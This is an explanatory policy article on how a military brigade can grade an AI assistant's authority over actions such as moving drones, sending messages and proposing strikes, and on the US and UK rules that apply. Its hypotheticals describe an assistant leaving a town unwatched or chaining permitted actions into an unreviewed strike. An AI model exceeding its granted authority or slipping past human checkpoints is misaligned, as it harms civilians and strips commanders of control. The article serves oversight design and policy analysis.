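- **Act after approval:** the system carries out the action once a person agrees.
- **Act unless vetoed:** the system announces the action, waits for a fixed time and goes ahead if nobody objects.
- **Act within set limits:** the system goes ahead without asking, inside boundaries that people have fixed beforehand.

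### A procedure in six steps

1. List every action the system can take.
2. Grade each action by reversibility, reach and speed.
3. Choose an authority level for each action.
4. Limit how often, where and for how long the system may take it.
5. Name a person who can stop it.
6. Write down what evidence would raise or lower the level.

The list of actions a system can take should be based on the permissions and connections that engineers have set up, because a sales brochure will leave out the small actions. An assistant may be able to save notes, mark a message as urgent, query an ally's database or close an alert. Even a routine action such as closing an alert may mean that nobody sees the warning again.

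Reversibility is how far an action's effects can be undone, rated using the four classes of effect, from fully reversible to permanent. Reach is how many people, machines and places a mistake can affect before anyone checks it. Speed covers how quickly the system can repeat the action and how soon a mistake does lasting harm.

A useful rule is to compare how long a system's mistake would take to cause lasting harm with how long people need to notice and stop it. If people are comfortably faster, the system can usually act without prior approval. If they are slower, a person should approve the action first, unless waiting would do more harm than the mistake.

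### Four actions of one assistant

Suppose the brigade in the convoy example rewrites its assistant's permissions. The assistant can search reports, move drone A, message a unit and propose a strike. The times in this table are invented:

| Action | Reach of a mistake | Time before lasting harm | Time to notice and stop it | Authority level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search reports | The user who reads the result | Usually no direct harm | n/a | Act within set limits |
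| Move drone A | One drone and the road it leaves | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | Act unless vetoed |
| Message a unit | A platoon, and anyone it tells | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | Act after approval |
| Propose a strike | Everyone near the target, if the commander agrees | The missile's flight time | Possibly days | Draft |

The assistant may search without approval, but only in the brigade's own records, because a search of an ally's database can show the ally what the brigade is interested in.

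The assistant announces that it will move drone A, then waits two minutes so that an officer who needs the drone elsewhere can object. If everyone is too busy to respond, the drone goes. This is acceptable because a wasted flight does little harm and the trucks might otherwise disappear. Drone B is watching the town, so the assistant needs approval to move it, even though the command is identical. The brigade's list therefore has separate entries for the two drones.

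Messages need approval because a platoon would act on a wrong one before headquarters noticed. A strike proposal stays a draft because, if the assistant could act after approval, one click by the commander would launch the missile. With a draft, the commander has to send the order through the normal targeting process, where the legal adviser and others see it.

The brigade then fills in the last three steps:

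| Action | Limits | Who can stop it | What would raise the level | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search reports | 200 an hour, own records only | Intelligence officer on duty | Already at the highest level | A search outside those records |
| Move drone A | Six moves an hour, inside one valley, until 18:00 | The drone's operator | 300 moves that officers judge sound afterwards | A move that leaves a priority area unwatched |
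| Message a unit | 20 a day, to the brigade's own units | Duty officer | 300 messages of one kind that needed no correction | A unit acts on a wrong message |
| Propose a strike | Ten a day, each with a picture less than 30 minutes old | Commander | Nothing the brigade can decide alone | Reviewers miss planted errors |

With a limit of ten strike proposals, the commander has half an hour to review each one in a five-hour block of work. If the assistant finds more targets, the brigade needs more reviewers before it raises the limit.

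Anyone authorized to stop an action needs a working control and a plan for what happens next. If the operator halts a move, drone A should return to its last approved position instead of hovering where it is. If the duty officer halts the messages, someone also has to call the units that received the wrong ones.

A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 300 messages without an error, that upper limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free messages, or 150 days at 20 a day. The brigade may well get a new model before then and have to restart the count. The record is also worthless if reviewers have come to approve messages without really checking them.

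Lowering a system's level of authority should be easier than raising it. The duty officer should be able to lower it immediately after a serious mistake. Raising it can wait for a scheduled review, led by someone who isn't trying to clear a backlog that night.

### When permitted actions combine

Permissions that are each sensible can together give a system authority that nobody would have granted it. Suppose the brigade's artillery battery has a standing order to fire at any missile launcher that headquarters reports in an evacuated valley. The assistant moves drone A there, and nobody objects. The assistant then mistakes a water tanker for a launcher and drafts the message "launcher at the crossroads". The duty officer approves this as a routine sighting report, and the battery fires. Neither the commander nor the legal adviser reviewed the strike, because the assistant never proposed one.

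The brigade graded the message by what a platoon might do with it and overlooked the battery's standing order, under which the message could trigger a strike. A message that can do that needs the same grade as a strike proposal. The correct grade therefore depends on the recipient's permissions as well as the assistant's, so a grade can become wrong when another unit changes its orders.

A limit on each action can also fail when the action is repeated. If the assistant may move a drone up to five kilometres at a time, six moves in an hour can take it 30 kilometres, perhaps across a border. A fixed boundary on the map prevents this.

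Checking every combination of actions is impractical, since an assistant with 30 possible actions has 900 sequences of two and 27,000 of three. Staff will find it easier to work backwards from the few outcomes the brigade most wants to prevent, such as a strike without legal review or a town left unwatched. For each outcome, they can identify the chains of permitted actions that lead to it and put a human checkpoint on a step those chains share.

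### What testing has to show

In a simple accuracy test, testers would ask the assistant where the trucks are and check the answer. The assistant could pass every time, even if it found the trucks by taking drone B away from the town. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices in an August 2026 paper, argue that testers should judge an agent's whole run, including the tools it used, what it stored in memory and what it delegated to other agents.

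The paper divides the case for fielding a system into a claim about how it must behave, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence applies to the system in use. With agents, the argument is the weakest part, for several reasons:

- An agent with a memory changes without a software update. The assistant that passed a test on Monday may have 400 new notes by Friday.
- An agent may choose new sources or tools while it works, and someone may add further agents after the test.
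- Agents that pass separately can conflict when they work together. One might send fuel trucks up a road because it is open, while another clears the same road for artillery fire because it is empty.
- Each step builds on the one before, so a small variation early in a run can lead to a very different result.

Testers therefore have to repeat the same task. Suppose the assistant leaves the town unwatched in 15% of runs. The chance of missing the problem is 85% with one test, 44% with five, and about 4% with 20.

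Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods can't support a broad claim such as "the assistant is safe". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. For the brigade, such claims might be:

- The assistant's permission covers two named drones in one valley, in daylight and without jamming.
- It reaches its answers by acceptable steps, which testers check in the log.
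- Software outside the model blocks any flight across the boundary, and testers have tried to get past it.
- Over 100 runs of the same task, testers know how often and how badly the results differ.

The third claim is the easiest to trust, because a tester can check a boundary without predicting what a language model will do. But it covers only harms that someone has thought to block.

Some evidence is available only once the system is in use, so the decision to field it has to be reviewed after that point. Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The brigade could let the permission for drone A lapse after 30 days, or immediately if the drone gets a new model, moves to another valley or meets a new kind of jamming.

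The paper does not establish how often military agents fail, because it reviews published methods and does not test an agent. Armed forces may also have better methods that they keep secret. The paper warns that an operator's presence doesn't guarantee human supervision, but it doesn't assess ways to test that supervision. The brigade would have to test its own officers with planted errors.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

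The main US policy on autonomy probably covers none of the assistant's four actions. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it does not cover moving an unarmed drone or sending a message. It also does not cover proposing a strike, unless the software counts as part of a weapon. The law of war still applies to the strike itself.

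For weapons, the directive's requirements overlap with the six steps. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. This rule works better for a missile that gets a new seeker than for an agent whose stored notes change every day.

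Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target objects and not people. The Pentagon can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Under the 2026 defence authorisation act, it must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

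President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text does not require this.

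Just Security calls for the update to explain where agents that plan and carry out several steps belong. It adds that autonomy may increasingly lie in the network that connects weapons. In the artillery example, each part looks ordinary by itself, and a review of the gun would find no autonomy.

### What Congress may add

The House's initial version of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual law that sets military policy, goes further than the Senate's on software that recommends. It would extend the Pentagon's rules to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including operational planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls this a "big change" and says groups of human planners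 have built-in checks that are hard to find inside an AI model.

A strike proposal would clearly fall under the House wording. The words "materially influence" might also cover moving drone B, since the move changed the evidence behind a strike. Much would depend on the details, which the Pentagon would have a year to write. The Pentagon would also have to set procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force.

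The Senate committee's version is more detailed about systems that act. Liang reports that it would require ways for people to supervise and stop these systems, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how the systems select targets. It would also create a collection of reports on failures and near misses. A brigade could use these reports, including those about mistakes made elsewhere, to decide whether to lower a system's authority level.

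Some of these requirements may be weaker than they sound. U.S. Senate Bill 4682, which uses similar language, would require supervision only "when appropriate given system design" and "to the maximum extent practicable". A contractor could design a system that nobody can practicably supervise, then argue that the requirement doesn't apply. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's independent test office to check these systems, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

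It is less clear how far the Senate version covers recommendations. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS reports that the same condition applies to planning attacks, which would include much decision support. It adds that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

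A June bill from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) comes closest to the grading procedure. It would sort each autonomous weapon or AI capability by the level of human judgment needed to reduce risks to personnel and civilians. But the brigade's assistant handles both searches and strike proposals, so a single category would either make officers approve every search or give strike proposals too little review.

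The same politicians also want more AI agents. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has one section on using agents "at scale and speed" and another on security standards for them.

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and appears to be the compromise. Negotiators may have changed or dropped provisions from either earlier version, so neither reliably shows what the final law contains.

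### Rules for the actions in between

US law already covers some decision-support systems. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. Maven would easily qualify, but an assistant that only 40 officers use to propose strikes would not.

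JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI across defence, including both planning tools and armed drones. It calls for more scrutiny where the risks are higher and makes senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation. This avoids the gap in American policy on decision support, but a general duty to manage risk still leaves a brigade to decide whether an assistant may move its last drone.

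In 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies issued guidance on the security of AI agents on an organisation's network. That security matters for every action the assistant takes, but the guidance is only advice and does not determine who may approve a strike.

| | Proposing a strike | Moving an unarmed drone or sending a message | Attacking a target | Attacking a network |
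|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | No | Yes | No |
| House version | Yes | Perhaps, if it influences a decision to use force | Yes | Unclear |
| Senate committee version | Reports differ | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Yes, if AI does it | Yes, if AI does it | Yes, if AI does it |

The largest gap in the American rules is for software that acts without using force, such as by flying drones, sending messages or editing maps in ways that shape a later strike. Until a rule covers these actions, each unit is responsible for grading them, and a busy unit may not do it.

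### What strict limits cost

Strict limits on a system's authority can get people killed. If an AI assistant detects rockets that will hit a platoon in 40 seconds, but the duty officer needs a minute to approve the warning, the warning will arrive too late.

Bill Bender, a retired US Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls shouldn't constrain AI unnecessarily. He expects the hard part to be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that AI policy can be out of date in six months and must account for what adversaries are doing. The Pentagon wrote in its January strategy that "speed wins".

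The rocket warning is a good argument against applying one strict level of approval to all messages. A false warning does little harm, so the brigade can let the assistant send "take cover" by itself and keep approval for everything else. The brigade should also be careful about limiting the number of warnings. If the assistant may send only five a day, soldiers will get no warning of a sixth attack. But soldiers who hear too many false alarms will start to ignore them, so a better limit would alert the duty officer after the fifth warning without blocking the next one.

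Even with separate levels of authority, some launchers will escape while strikes are under review. To weigh those escapes against the mistaken strikes that review prevents, a commander needs figures for both.

The brigade can collect similar figures for messages without giving the assistant more authority, by keeping the approval step and recording what the assistant would have sent without it. Suppose that in a month the assistant drafts 400 messages, officers correct 12 of them, and approval delays the other 388 by an average of three minutes, or about 19 hours in total. That delay is justified if one of the 12 errors would have sent a platoon into a minefield, but probably not if all 12 were spelling mistakes in place names that everyone would have understood.

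Rounds's six months apply to permissions as well as restrictions. A new model may make an old limit unnecessary, but it also makes the old test results less relevant. If the permission and its limits expire on the same day, the brigade has to review both before the assistant can move another drone.
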